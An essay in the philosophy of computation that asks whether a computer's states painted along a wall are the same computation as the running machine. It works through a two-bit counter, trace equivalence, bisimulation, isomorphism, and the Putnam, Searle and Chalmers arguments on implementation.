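# Is an algorithm written out on a wall the same computation as a running computer?

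## The question and what is needed to state it

A computer that runs an algorithm passes through a series of states, and a rule determines which state comes next. Mathematicians can study such rules without thinking about machines. Philosophers of computation ask what a physical thing has to be like for such a rule to be true of it, and why a calculator seems to compute while a rock seems not to. Their answers matter outside computer science because, on one popular view, carrying out the right computation is enough to have a mind.

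Suppose somebody halts a computer after every step, copies down its complete state, and paints the copies along a wall from left to right. The wall preserves the order of the states but not the activity, because the paint doesn't change. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a case of this kind in a two-sentence footnote to a survey of objections to consciousness in digital machines. They compare an algorithm laid out on a wall, "in a purely spatial dimension", with a computer running it, and grant that both preserve all the functional relationships that concern the order of state transitions. But they suggest that the two are built differently and relate differently to time, and that this seems to be enough to make them distinct processes "in an important sense", which they don't explain.

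The footnote belongs to the fifth of the survey's fourteen objections, that physical time matters. Campero and colleagues classify each objection by level and by force. The three levels, taken from the neuroscientist David Marr, are the outputs a system gives for its inputs (level 1), the algorithm that produces those outputs (level 2), and the underlying physical structure (level 3). A degree 1 objection, if sound, damages the theory that computation determines consciousness but leaves open the possibility that digital machines could be conscious. A sound degree 2 objection makes consciousness in such machines unlikely in practice, and a sound degree 3 objection makes it impossible. They classify the objection about physical time as level 2, degree 1. The usual models of computation count steps and ignore how long each step takes, so making timing part of a computation departs from their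 strict definition. Campero and colleagues think it is still in the spirit of those models, with a richer conception of what a computational process is.

The wall supports that proposal only if the wall and the computer carry out different computations whose states come in the same order. In that case, order can't be all there is to a computation. If the wall carries out no computation, the comparison shows much less, because it only contrasts a computer with something that doesn't compute, as a comparison with a photograph of a computer would. So before considering timing or architecture, we need to ask what would have to be true of a wall for it to compute anything.

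### A counter small enough to check by hand

Take a two-bit counter, which has two cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. Its four possible states are 00, 01, 10 and 11. At each step it receives an input of 0 or 1. Input 0 adds one to the count, modulo 4, so 11 rolls over to 00. Input 1 resets the counter to 00.

A state is the complete condition of the system at one step. *The Generic Model of Computation* (2012) describes an algorithm as a set of states and a function from each state to the next, and requires a state to hold all the information that determines later behaviour. The past can therefore affect later behaviour only through what the present state stores. The counter's state 01, for example, contains no information about how the counter reached it.

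The transition rule leads from the present state and the input to the next state. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, writes such rules as a list with one entry for each pair of a state and an input. (He gives each entry an output as well, but allows variants without one, and the counter can do without.) Four states and two inputs make eight entries, and the full list is the transition table:

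| Present state | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 00 |
| 10 | 11 | 00 |
| 11 | 00 | 00 |

If the counter starts at 00 and receives the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, it goes through the states 00, 01, 10, 00, 01. This sequence is the trace of the run, a term that Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, uses for the states a machine goes through on one particular occasion. The run takes four steps but uses only three of the eight entries, because the first and last steps are both the move from 00 on input 0. The counter never enters state 11.

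Many different machines could produce the same trace. The run used only three entries, and the other five can be filled in 4⁵, or 1,024, ways (the original counter is one of them), all of which give a machine that would produce this run on these inputs. If the painter leaves the inputs off the wall, the trace determines even less. A counter modulo 3 that was never reset would produce the same sequence, 00, 01, 10, 00, 01. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, make the general point that an isolated trajectory doesn't settle which computation is going on, whereas a real computational mechanism is an organised space of possible trajectories.

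The question is difficult partly because of the word "computation". In *Computation and State Machines*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2008) starts from the simplest definition he can find, on which a computation is a sequence of steps. A separate object, the state machine, generates such sequences. It consists of a set of states, some of them initial, and a relation that determines which steps it can take. On this definition, the sequence of five states is itself the computation. The wall displays that sequence about as well as a printout would, so the answer to "is it the same computation?" is yes, but that answer is not very interesting. The harder question is whether anything about the wall corresponds to the machine that produced the sequence.

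### Program text, trace or table

"Written out on a wall" can mean at least three things. The footnote by Campero and colleagues fits more than one of them, because they mention both an algorithm described on the wall, which suggests a program, and the order of state transitions, which suggests a run.

Suppose first that the wall carries the program text. Two lines are enough for the counter. If the input is 1, set both bits to 0; otherwise flip the right-hand bit, and flip the left-hand bit too if the right-hand one was 1. A reader could work out any run from these instructions, but no run appears on the wall. In *A Case against the GO TO Statement*, a short note of 1968, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra contrasted the program, "spread out in text space", with the process, "spread out in time". He thought the process was the programmer's true subject matter, even though the programmer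 leaves a machine to produce it. No machine carries out the program on the wall. Chalmers insists on much the same distinction when he calls programs syntactic objects and their implementations real physical systems, with causation going on inside them.

The written wall, strictly speaking, is a wall with the trace on it, which reads 00, 01, 10, 00, 01 from left to right. It has a better claim than the program text to being the same computation as the running computer, because each stage the computer went through has a counterpart in the paint. But the wall loses the return to a single state. The counter was in state 01 twice, while the wall has two separate patches of paint for it, one followed by 10 and the other by bare brick.

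The complete transition table would contain more than the trace, since it has entries for 11 although the run never got there. But it wouldn't mark any state as the present one or put the states into the order of a run. A person could turn it into a working counter by keeping a finger on the current row and moving the finger as inputs came in, but then person, finger and wall would make up the counter together. Chalmers accepts such arrangements, arguing that a demon who maintained the right causal organisation among marks on paper could implement even a mind. Tables also grow quickly. A 32-bit version of the counter would need 2³³ entries, more than eight billion, while its program would still fit on a postcard. Chalmers's example of a complex machine, with a thousand components that take ten values each, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

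### What a physical counter has to do

So far the counter is an abstract object. Implementation is the relation between it and a physical system, such as a chip, that carries it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* presents the problem of how a concrete thing can perform a computation when an abstract mathematical formalism defines what the computation is. Many answers begin with a mapping, a rule that assigns an abstract state to each relevant physical state. In a chip with two memory cells, the mapping might assign 0 to low voltage and 1 to high voltage, so that a low cell followed by a high one counts as 01.

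That condition alone is very easy for the chip to meet. Chalmers adds that the chip's physical states must cause one another in the pattern of the table. For every entry, if the chip is in a state that maps to the old abstract state and receives the matching input, it must reliably be caused to enter a state that maps to the new one. This gives eight conditions for the counter, and the run above exercises three of them. The other five concern counterfactuals, or what would have happened had things been different. For example, if the second input had been 1, the chip would have gone from 01 back to 00. Ma and Kanai likewise do not count a system as implementing a computation merely because someone can map its sequence of states onto the computation afterwards.

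What the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the simple mapping account requires less. It requires only that whenever the system is in a state that maps to one abstract state, it actually goes into a state that maps to the next. What the system would do in states that never occur doesn't matter. But the account still involves a system that goes from one state to another, and the written wall as a whole stays in the same state all day. To apply the account to the wall, one would have to treat positions along it as moments in time.

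The philosopher John Searle (1990) discussed a different, better-known wall in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He claimed that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same form as the program. The molecules don't matter in the case of the written wall, because its states are painted on it for anyone to read, and they don't move.

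### Same computation, same mind?

Whether the wall carries out the same computation as the computer is one question. Whether a mind that depends on that computation would be present in the wall is another. (The two-bit counter is no help with the second. Picture instead a very long wall with the states of whatever computation would suffice for a mind, if any would.)

Computational functionalism is the view that having the right computational organisation is enough for having a mind or being conscious, though definitions vary. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique, includes in the view a commitment to representations that have content. Chalmers, who defends a version of the view as the thesis of computational sufficiency, defines computation without reference to content. Campero and colleagues describe computational organisation roughly as "physical processes in which information is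 processed in systematic ways", and admit that the exact definition is unsettled. Read strictly, the word "processes" would rule out the algorithm on the wall, but the description is too rough to settle the question.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) observe in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that the view is popular among computer scientists but not universally accepted. Their model combines evidence about a system with one's confidence in various theories, sorted by which of five levels of description each theory treats as critical for consciousness. Computation is one of those levels. For current language models, the resulting credences run from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, and the choice of level affects that spread as much as the reading of the evidence does. They present the spread as a sign of sensitivity to assumptions and warn against treating it as an established range.

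Given functionalism, if an algorithm written on a wall is the same computation as a computer running it, then the wall has a mind whenever the computer does. A functionalist whose account of implementation counts the wall as computing would have to accept this, and would more likely make the account stricter. If the wall isn't performing the computation, it doesn't follow that the wall has no mind. The right computation could be sufficient for a mind without being necessary, so ruling out a mind takes a further premise.

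The reason for answering no also matters. Campero and colleagues include the objection that computation depends on what a system would have done, while consciousness presumably depends only on what it does. Someone persuaded by this could deny that the wall computes, because it lacks the counterfactuals, and still doubt that the lack matters to experience. *From Maps to Metabolism* reports a broader charge by Lerchner, the "abstraction fallacy", which is the mistake of treating abstract computational descriptions as intrinsic physical processes. The algorithm on the wall seems to be only a description, with no process. But by Ma and Kanai's account, Lerchner takes computation to presuppose consciousness, so a running computer would be no more able than the wall to produce it.

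There are several reasons to deny that the wall computes, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the rest. On a causal account, the wall doesn't compute if no state on it brings about the next. On a counterfactual account, it doesn't compute if there is no fact about what a different input would have led to. On semantic accounts, which hold that there is no computation without representation, the answer depends on whether the marks represent anything in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a 2024 proposal by Anderson and Piccinini, on which a physical state must be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the abstract state it maps to. The wall has trouble meeting this condition too, because anyone who knows which of the two patches marked 01 they are looking at knows more about what follows than they could learn from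 "01" alone. The differences in timing and machine layout that Campero and colleagues had in mind would be another kind of reason.

Changes to the wall can separate these grounds. If a row of lamps replaced the paint and a timer lit the states one after another, the states would follow each other in time, but none would affect the next. If each group of lamps were wired to set off the next, each state would also cause the one after it, but the row would still go from 01 to 10 even if somebody pressed reset.

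## When two computations count as the same

Whether the row of wired lamps still counts as the same computation as the counter depends on how much two systems must have in common. Computer scientists have several standards for this, and they state them for abstract systems, whatever the material, so the standards are easy to apply to a wall once we decide what on it counts as a state and what counts as a move. To make the strongest case for the written wall, we can treat each patch of paint as a state, say that each patch "leads" to the one on its right, and have the painter add the inputs between the patches.

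### The same answers

One loose standard counts two computations as the same if they give the same output for every input, whatever happens in between. Sorting is the usual example. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until a pass makes no swaps. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. On the list 4, 3, 2, 1, the first pass of bubble sort moves the 4 to the end, leaving 3, 2, 1, 4. Merge sort never produces that list, because it sorts the halves into 3, 4 and 1, 2 and then merges them. Both methods finish with 1, 2, 3, 4.

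Two methods of sorting the same list can require very different amounts of work. The logician Yiannis Moschovakis proves a bound for merge sort in *What Is an Algorithm?* (2000) that gives at most 10,240 comparisons for a list of 1,024 items. Bubble sort can need 523,776. Campero and colleagues use the same two methods to distinguish what function a system computes from how it computes it, and they point out that consciousness might depend on both. They leave open what makes two physical processes follow the same method.

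Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, calls giving the same answers too coarse a standard. A fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network gives the same answers as a brute-force search through all the possibilities, but the two are clearly different algorithms. Requiring identical program text is too strict, since adding a comment would then make a new algorithm, so the useful standards lie somewhere between these two.

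The written wall fails even the coarse standard, which requires only the same output for each input. If the counter's last state is its output, the wall has the right answer for the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, which is 01, but no answer for 0, 0, 0, 0, for which the counter gives 00. A list of questions and answers would do better. A printed multiplication table, for example, has the right product for every pair of numbers in it, though few people would say that it multiplies.

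### One run or every run

A different standard is based on the steps between input and output. The text on the wall and the counter share a trace of these steps, but sharing one trace is a weak requirement. The counter modulo 3 also shares that trace but gives different answers on other runs, so one shared trace doesn't guarantee that two computations have the same function.

A stronger criterion has to compare every run that two systems could make. Process theory, the branch of computer science that studies how systems act and interact, has a standard way of doing this. *A Short Introduction to Process Theory* (Middelburg, 2016) describes a system by its states (one of them initial), its actions, and its transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action, and a state to which that action leads. In process theory, a "trace" is a sequence of actions that is possible from the initial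 state, so it leaves out the states. Two systems are trace equivalent if they have the same set of traces.

For some purposes, only the sequences of actions a system can perform matter. Middelburg's example is a counter that can go up or down by one and has an upper bound. At every point in a run, the number of ups so far minus the number of downs must lie between zero and the bound. Any system whose possible action sequences are exactly those that obey this rule can serve as a bounded counter, however it works internally.

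If the only actions of our two-bit counter are the inputs 0 and 1, every sequence of inputs is possible, so the counter is trace equivalent to a box with a single state and two buttons that do nothing. The actions have to include something that an observer can see. Suppose the counter has a display that shows only its low bit, the right-hand one, and each action consists of an input and what the display then shows. On the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0 the display shows 1, 0, 0, 1, which the single-state box can't do.

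The written wall isn't trace equivalent to the counter on any such choice. There are sixteen possible input sequences of length four, and the wall covers only one of them and the shorter sequences that begin it. More generally, *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007), a paper on formal models of algorithms, takes equivalence to mean that two algorithms "behave the same way in all possible situations". The wall can't meet this requirement because it records only one situation.

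### Matching each other move by move

Unlike trace equivalence, which compares whole sequences, bisimulation compares the options open at each step. Middelburg's definition pairs states of one system with states of the other, under two conditions. First, the initial states must be paired. Second, whenever either system can make a move from one of two paired states, the other system must be able to make a move with the same label from the other state, and the two resulting states must also be paired. The systems are bisimilar if some pairing meets both conditions.

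The pairing needn't be one to one. Take a parity machine with two states, even and odd. Input 0 switches it from one to the other, input 1 resets it to even, and its display shows 0 for even and 1 for odd. It keeps less information than the counter, but as long as we see only the counter's low bit, the two are bisimilar:

| Counter state | Partner | Both receive 0 | Both receive 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
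| 00 | even | 01 and odd, both show 1 | 00 and even, both show 0 |
| 01 | odd | 10 and even, both show 0 | 00 and even, both show 0 |
| 10 | even | 11 and odd, both show 1 | 00 and even, both show 0 |
| 11 | odd | 00 and even, both show 0 | 00 and even, both show 0 |

Every result is again a pair from the first two columns, so each machine can always match the other's moves. If the display showed both bits, the machines would no longer match. The states 00 and 10 are both paired with "even", but the next 0 takes 00 to 01 and 10 to 11, and the parity machine has only one move to match both. Whether two systems count as the same therefore depends on what we choose to observe.

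For the counter, bisimulation adds nothing to trace equivalence, because the counter is deterministic, meaning that each sequence of actions can lead to only one state. Suppose that two deterministic systems are trace equivalent, and pair the states that they reach by the same sequence. If the first system can then perform a further action, the longer sequence is a trace of both systems. The second system can be in only one state after the shorter sequence, so that state must also allow the further action, and the two new states again form a pair. The same argument works in the other direction, so the pairing is a bisimulation. Middelburg states the result for a slightly wider class of systems, and *Reactive concurrent programming revisited* has a version for deterministic programs that react to a stream of inputs.

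If the actions to be matched include only inputs and outward responses, two deterministic machines are bisimilar whenever they respond alike to every series of inputs, however different their inner workings. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to use bisimulation to say when two minds are the same. A functionalist who wants inner workings to count has to include them in what must match.

The two standards can give different results when the same action can lead a system to different states. *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (Apt and Olderog, 2022) takes the standard example, a pair of vending machines, from the computer scientist Robin Milner. In the first machine, a coin leads to a state in which the customer can choose tea or coffee. In the second, a coin leads either to a state that offers only tea or to one that offers only coffee, and the customer can't choose which. Both machines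 have the same traces: a coin followed by tea, a coin followed by coffee, and the beginnings of these sequences.

The two machines aren't bisimilar. Suppose their states could be paired. When the first machine takes a coin, the second might match it by moving to its tea-only state, so those two states would have to be partners. But the first machine can now serve coffee and the second can't. The same problem arises with tea if the second moves to its coffee-only state. A customer who wants coffee always gets it from the first machine and only sometimes from the second. These two standards have many others between them. *Failure Trace Semantics for a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (2020) describes a spectrum of them, with bisimulation as the finest.

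Bisimulation is stricter than a comparison of what systems actually do, because it also compares the options they leave unused. A receipt for a coin and a cup of tea could come from either vending machine, but "After any coin, coffee is available" is true only of the first. Hennessy–Milner logic is a formal language for statements of this kind, about what a system can or must be able to do next. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (Girlando and Montesi, 2026) includes a computer-checked version of the theorem that two systems are bisimilar exactly when the same statements of this logic are true of both, at least if each action has only finitely many possible results.

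The written wall shows one run of the counter. The counter can therefore match every move along the wall, but the wall can't match every move the counter could make. At the first patch marked 01, the wall continues only on input 0, while the counter could also go back to 00 on input 1.

A painter could add the missing continuations by painting a branching tree that covers all sixteen input sequences of length four. This tree takes 31 patches and matches the counter for four steps. If it branched forever, it would be bisimilar to the counter, with infinitely many patches representing the counter's four states.

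### Matching tables exactly

Isomorphism rules out such padding. It requires a one-to-one pairing, so that each state of one machine has exactly one partner in the other and none is left over. Moschovakis gives the definition for abstract machines. Write σ(x, s) for the state that follows s on input x in the first machine, σ′ for the same thing in the second, and ρ(s) for the partner of s. The initial states must be partners, and for every input and state

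ρ(σ(x, s)) = σ′(x, ρ(s)).

The equation means that moving first and then switching to the partner gives the same result as switching first and then moving. Moschovakis's machines receive one input that stays fixed for the whole run, and the pairing must also preserve their final states and outputs. The counter takes a new input at each step and never finishes, but the equation applies to it in the same way.

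For example, engineers often build counters that use Gray code, an ordering in which only one bit changes at a time: 00, 01, 11, 10. If such a counter has the same reset as the ordinary one, we can pair 00 with 00, 01 with 01, 10 with 11 and 11 with 10, and the two transition tables agree entry by entry. On input 0, the ordinary counter goes from 01 to 10, whose partner is 11, and the Gray counter goes from 01 to 11. The two machines differ only in the labels on their states. The parity machine has two states and the endless tree has infinitely many, so neither is isomorphic to these four-state counters.

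*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) discusses an even stricter relation, behavioural equivalence, which does not allow renaming. Two algorithms are behaviourally equivalent only if they have the same states, initial states and transition function. Under this relation, the ordinary counter and the Gray counter again count as different.

Suppose the wall instead shows the complete transition table, with 00 marked as the initial state. If we treat the four row labels as states and the eight entries as moves, each label corresponds to a state of the counter and each entry matches one of the counter's moves. The table on the wall is therefore isomorphic to the table of the running counter, so it also passes the looser tests of bisimulation and trace equivalence. A wall with only one trace on it fails all three tests. Both walls are equally static, and the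 one with the full table passes only because it has more written on it.

### Is there a fact about "the same algorithm"?

When programmers say that two programs use the same algorithm, they usually mean something looser than matching tables and stricter than matching answers, rather than any of these relations. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of it in a list of problems for the twenty-first century, though he called the request "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich share his doubt and argue that no precise equivalence relation captures the ordinary notion.

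Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers has two versions. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder. From 12 and 42 it gets 6 and 12 in one step, and since 6 divides 12, it outputs 6 in the next. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until they are equal, going through 12 and 30, 12 and 18, 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6. The two versions go through different states and take different numbers of steps, yet mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. Translating both into a simpler machine language doesn't settle whether they are the same algorithm. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the translation would erase the difference in dispute.

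The answer also depends on what somebody wants the algorithm for. Suppose one program feeds its output to another. The combined program can store all of the first program's output, which is fast but takes memory, or it can recompute each character whenever the second program needs it, which saves memory but takes much longer. For somebody using a device with little memory, these are two algorithms, but somebody with time and memory to spare may see one algorithm implemented in two ways.

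The hardest example to answer comes from the way Blass sorts exam papers. He divides them into small stacks, sorts each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merges the stacks in pairs. If each stack holds a single paper, this is merge sort. If one stack holds all the papers, it is insertion sort, which everybody regards as a different algorithm. For a fixed number of papers, a series of small changes in stack size leads from one to the other, and each change seems too trivial to make a new algorithm. But an equivalence relation is transitive, so if each change leaves the algorithm the same, merge sort and insertion sort must be the same algorithm.

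It seems right that this is only the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap, and that mathematicians can still define precise substitutes for vague words. But that doesn't help Shore much. Blass and colleagues expect any worthwhile substitute to suit a particular purpose, so that different purposes will yield different relations, and they deny that any one of these is *the* relation.

Moschovakis had proposed a precise definition eight years earlier. He starts by asking which machine we should identify with merge sort. A compiler can turn the method into a machine that sorts the left half first, the right half first, or both at once, and these machines aren't isomorphic. Grouping them together because they all implement merge sort would presuppose what we want to define. Moschovakis therefore identifies the algorithm with the recursive equations behind all of them. The main equation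 defines a list with at most one item as already sorted and any other list as sorted by merging its sorted halves, and it doesn't specify which half to sort first.

He calls a system of such equations, taken as a mathematical object, a "recursor". Two recursors model the same algorithm if they are isomorphic, so reordering the equations or replacing the objects they deal with by exact structural copies does not change the algorithm. He then treats machines as implementations of algorithms.

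This gives definite answers, though not always the ones a programmer would expect. If one version of a program computes an intermediate value twice, and another computes it once and reuses it, the corresponding recursors aren't isomorphic. Moschovakis accepts that result and calls the second version an optimisation of the first, but he concedes that his relation is "very fine" and that the theory needs coarser ones to be useful. The two sides are therefore closer than they look, since his precise relation separates programs that people often lump together, and Blass and colleagues say that any precise relation will do something of the kind. Moschovakis (2021), in *Elementary recursive algorithms*, still wrote that no precise definition of algorithms was generally accepted.

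Instead of asking whether two programs that compute the same function are the same, Doubrovinski measures the distance between them. A chain of translators turns one program into the other, and each translator must preserve the function of every program, not just the one it is applied to. A translator's complexity is the length of its shortest description. Each chain is scored by its most complex translator, and the distance is the lowest score of any chain. Renaming a variable takes only a simple translator, while some pairs of programs are arbitrarily far apart. But because only the most complex translator counts, a long chain of simple changes adds no more distance than one of them. A fairly simple translator could recognise Blass's exam-sorting program and make its stacks slightly larger, and applying it repeatedly would lead from merge sort to insertion sort without adding to the distance.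 The measure therefore doesn't seem to capture the difference between the two sorting methods, which the example was about.

The case of the wall doesn't depend on how this argument is settled. If the wall carries the counter's program text, it expresses the same algorithm as the program in the machine because the text is the same, as it would be in a closed book. If the wall carries a trace, it has less of the algorithm than the program text does. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, and the wall would have only one of them.

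Blass and colleagues note that a single trace, the record of a computation that turns x into y, can serve as a formal proof that the function has the value y at x. The trace on the wall, with its inputs, proves that a counter that starts at 00 and receives 0, 0, 1, 0 ends at 01. Movement would not make the proof any stronger.

### What the formal standards leave out

The transition table on the wall is harder to dismiss, because it meets every condition for isomorphism. Middelburg first explains an arrow from one state to another informally, as meaning that the system "is capable of changing its state" by performing the action. But the formal definition keeps only the triple of state, action and next state, and a chip and a painted table can both supply the eight triples. In the chip, 01 leads to 10 on input 0 because voltages change when the input arrives, while on the wall it does so because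 somebody painted 10 in the right place. The equation for isomorphism requires only that the triples correspond, regardless of what makes them true.

The same gap appears in the usual explanation of bisimulation. Middelburg describes bisimilar systems as those an experimenter could not tell apart by detecting only which actions they perform. The table and the chip are bisimilar by the formal definition, but an experimenter could tell them apart by pressing a button, because the chip would respond and the wall would not. The explanation assumes that both systems act, and the mathematics cannot express that assumption.

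One could add the requirement that transitions be events. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2019), in *Understanding Computation*, start from a similar idea, with a process that generates actions over time and an observer who follows them. This excludes the painted table, but only by assumption, so it wouldn't persuade someone who thought that order along a wall could substitute for order in time. Events also aren't enough to make a system a counter, as the row of timed lamps shows.

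Formal sameness can't settle whether the wall computes, because a diagram of transitions can have the same structure as a system that undergoes them. Any test based only on structure will therefore give the same result for both. This leaves open what a physical thing must be like to undergo the transitions rather than just depict them.

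## What a physical system must do to carry out a computation

Suppose a rock lying in the sun warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and then T+3 during the morning. If we let T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, just like a circuit that keeps inverting its own output. On the simple mapping account, this match is enough for the rock to carry out the same computation as the circuit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show how little the account requires.

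A rock changes as it warms up, unlike a painted transition table. But if warming up is enough for computation, the condition is too easy to meet. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who introduced the simple mapping account in the 1960s, argued in 1988 that an ordinary rock would implement every finite automaton.

### Putnam's seven minutes

Putnam's proof, which Chalmers goes through, is mainly about automata that take no input, so each state has exactly one successor. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. He tries to show that any object, such as a rock, implements this automaton between 12:00 and 12:07 by going through the sequence ABABABA.

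He starts from a principle about physics, that no ordinary object is ever in exactly the same total condition twice. Gravitational and electromagnetic signals from natural clocks reach every such object, so its condition at 12:03 differs at least minutely from its condition at 12:01. (Chalmers accepts this for the sake of argument, though he thinks signals from several sources might sometimes cancel out.)

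Next, Putnam divides the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 into one-minute intervals. He collects all the total conditions the rock passes through in the first minute and calls the collection s₁. The second minute gives s₂, and so on up to s₇. Since no condition recurs, these collections don't overlap, and the rock's condition at each moment belongs to exactly one of them.

He then groups the collections, counting the rock as in state a if it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b if it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. So over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If a maps to A and b to B, it has gone through ABABABA, as required.

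Putnam also wanted each state to cause the next. He argued that a mathematically omniscient being who knew that the rock was in state a at a certain time, and knew the conditions at its surface from then on, could work out that the rock would go into state b.

The proof works for any automaton. For example, we can treat the rock as our two-bit counter, at least while the counter receives only 0s, by counting s₁ and s₅ as 00, s₂ and s₆ as 01, s₃ and s₇ as 10, and s₄ as 11. The rock's states then follow the sequence 00, 01, 10, 11, 00, 01, 10. If implementing the right automaton were enough for having a mind, rocks would have minds, so Putnam concluded that computational functionalism can't be the foundation for a theory of mind.

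Many readers object that a and b are contrived states. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. He also rejects the complaint that the states change with time, because each one is a fixed collection of physical conditions and Putnam uses the clock only to pick them out.

The written wall is an ordinary object too, so Putnam's proof applies to it. But the proof applies equally to a bare wall, and the automaton need not be the one described in the writing. So under the simple mapping account the wall computes, but the inscription plays no part in making it do so.

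### Searle's wall

Searle reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. He starts from the familiar idea that a computer can be made of almost anything. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. According to Searle, the standard definition of a computer requires no such effect, only an assignment of 0s and 1s, and people can assign 0s and 1s to anything. He therefore claims that his wall runs Wordstar, and that a big enough wall runs any program that the brain runs.

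Searle didn't say how to find Wordstar in the wall. The philosopher Jack Copeland supplied a method, which Scheutz describes in *Do Walls Compute After All?* In this method, someone runs Wordstar on a real computer for a certain number of steps and records the contents of every register at each step. They then divide a stretch of the wall's history into one interval for each step, and label the wall's condition in each interval with the corresponding entry in the record.

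Copeland objects to this procedure because the computer did all the computing and the labels for the wall came afterwards, because the labels cover only one stretch of time, and because they don't specify what the wall would have done if somebody had pressed a different key. He therefore requires that an acceptable labelling not be made up after the fact and that it correctly describe what the system would have done in other circumstances. Scheutz replies that a more elaborate version of Putnam's construction, which treats the surface of an object as the source of its inputs, meets both requirements. He concludes that we still lack an adequate definition of implementation, though he is optimistic about the computational view of the mind.

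The record in Copeland's procedure is much the same as the inscription on the written wall. Nobody can find Wordstar in Searle's wall without that record, which is kept somewhere else, while the written wall has the record on its surface.

Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation that included causal relations among program states could probably avoid the conclusion that everything computes everything. But he thought this wouldn't help much, because 0s and 1s aren't physical features like mass. In his view, something is a 0 only because somebody treats it as one.

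However, the same kind of reasoning leads to absurd results elsewhere. A wall that stands still relative to the street moves at about 30 kilometres per second relative to the Sun, and for any other speed below that of light, there is a frame of reference in which the wall moves at that speed. Nobody concludes that the wall is moving at every speed, or that motion isn't real. Similarly, any string of letters declares war in some possible code, but a shopping list doesn't declare war. We say that the wall has a speed relative to a particular frame, and that the letters have a meaning in a particular language. In the same way, we could say that an object implements an automaton under a particular mapping.

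Leaving out the mapping also creates a problem for Searle. His wall would be in all four of the counter's states at once, because for each state some labelling puts the wall in it. Something that is always in every state never changes state, so the wall would never run anything, and neither would a desktop computer.

This reply preserves the objectivity of implementation, but it doesn't by itself separate good mappings from bad ones. The wall still runs Wordstar under Copeland's labelling. To avoid that result, we need a stricter condition on what the object does.

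### What would have followed

Chalmers lets physical states be mapped to computational states as freely as Putnam does, but sets a stricter condition on the transitions between them. On the simple mapping account, it is enough that state b followed state a on the occasions when the rock was in a. Chalmers requires a strong conditional, meaning that if the system were in a, however it got there, it would go into b. He compares this to gravity, which wouldn't be a law if bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions.

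Putnam's rock doesn't satisfy strong conditionals even for the steps it takes. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a condition that belongs to none of the seven collections. Putnam's omniscient being could predict the rock's next state only if it knew about the rock's surroundings during the next interval, and Chalmers regards that as cheating. He says it is no more interesting than saying that fixing the rock's next state fixes the rock's next state.

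Putnam's construction also covers only the states that the automaton reaches during the run. Suppose that the automaton has two more states, C and D, with C leading to D, and that this run never reaches them. The construction doesn't assign any physical condition of the rock to C. The simple mapping account allows this, because "whenever the rock is in C, it goes into D" is true if the rock is never in C. But a strong conditional about C requires some physical condition that counts as C and that would lead to D if the rock were in it.

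Putnam had anticipated part of this objection. He thought that counterfactuals depend on a vague notion of how similar one possible world is to another, and that this notion is even less clear than implementation. His worry may be fair for the claim that the rock wouldn't have gone into state b if it hadn't been in state a, since we have to decide which alternative to consider. Chalmers's conditionals don't require that choice, because they cover all, or perhaps nearly all, the situations in which the system is in state a.

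### Clocks, dials and notebooks

Having rejected Putnam's proof, Chalmers shows how to repair it. Suppose the object contains a clock, meaning a part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, a part that stays in whatever position somebody puts it. Take an automaton in which A and B lead to each other, and so do C and D. We can assign its states to combinations of dial position and clock tick:

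| Dial position | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B |
| 2 | C | D | C | D |

On the actual run the dial is at 1, and the object goes through A, B, A, B. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone through C, D, C, D. Whichever of these physical states the object is in, the next tick takes it to a state that counts as the right successor, so every strong conditional holds. The last tick needs a successor too, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out of states. The same method works for every automaton without input.

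Chalmers gives a mark on a rock as an example of a dial. By that standard, the written wall is also a dial, with a different position for every way of painting it. If somebody hung a reliable clock on it, the wall and clock together would implement every automaton that takes no input. But this would be true whether the wall showed the states of a computer or a recipe for soup.

Chalmers blames the problem on automata that take no input. Their states form a single chain that ends in a cycle, or at most a few such chains, which is far too little structure to describe a mind. Even if a human life follows only one path, the person would have acted differently in other circumstances, and a description of that one path leaves this out.

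Matching the clock's ticks to the counter's states becomes a problem once the counter has its reset back. Suppose that tick 2 counts as 01. On input 0 the counter should go to 10, and on input 1 it should go to 00. The clock moves to tick 3 in either case, and tick 3 can't count as both 10 and 00.

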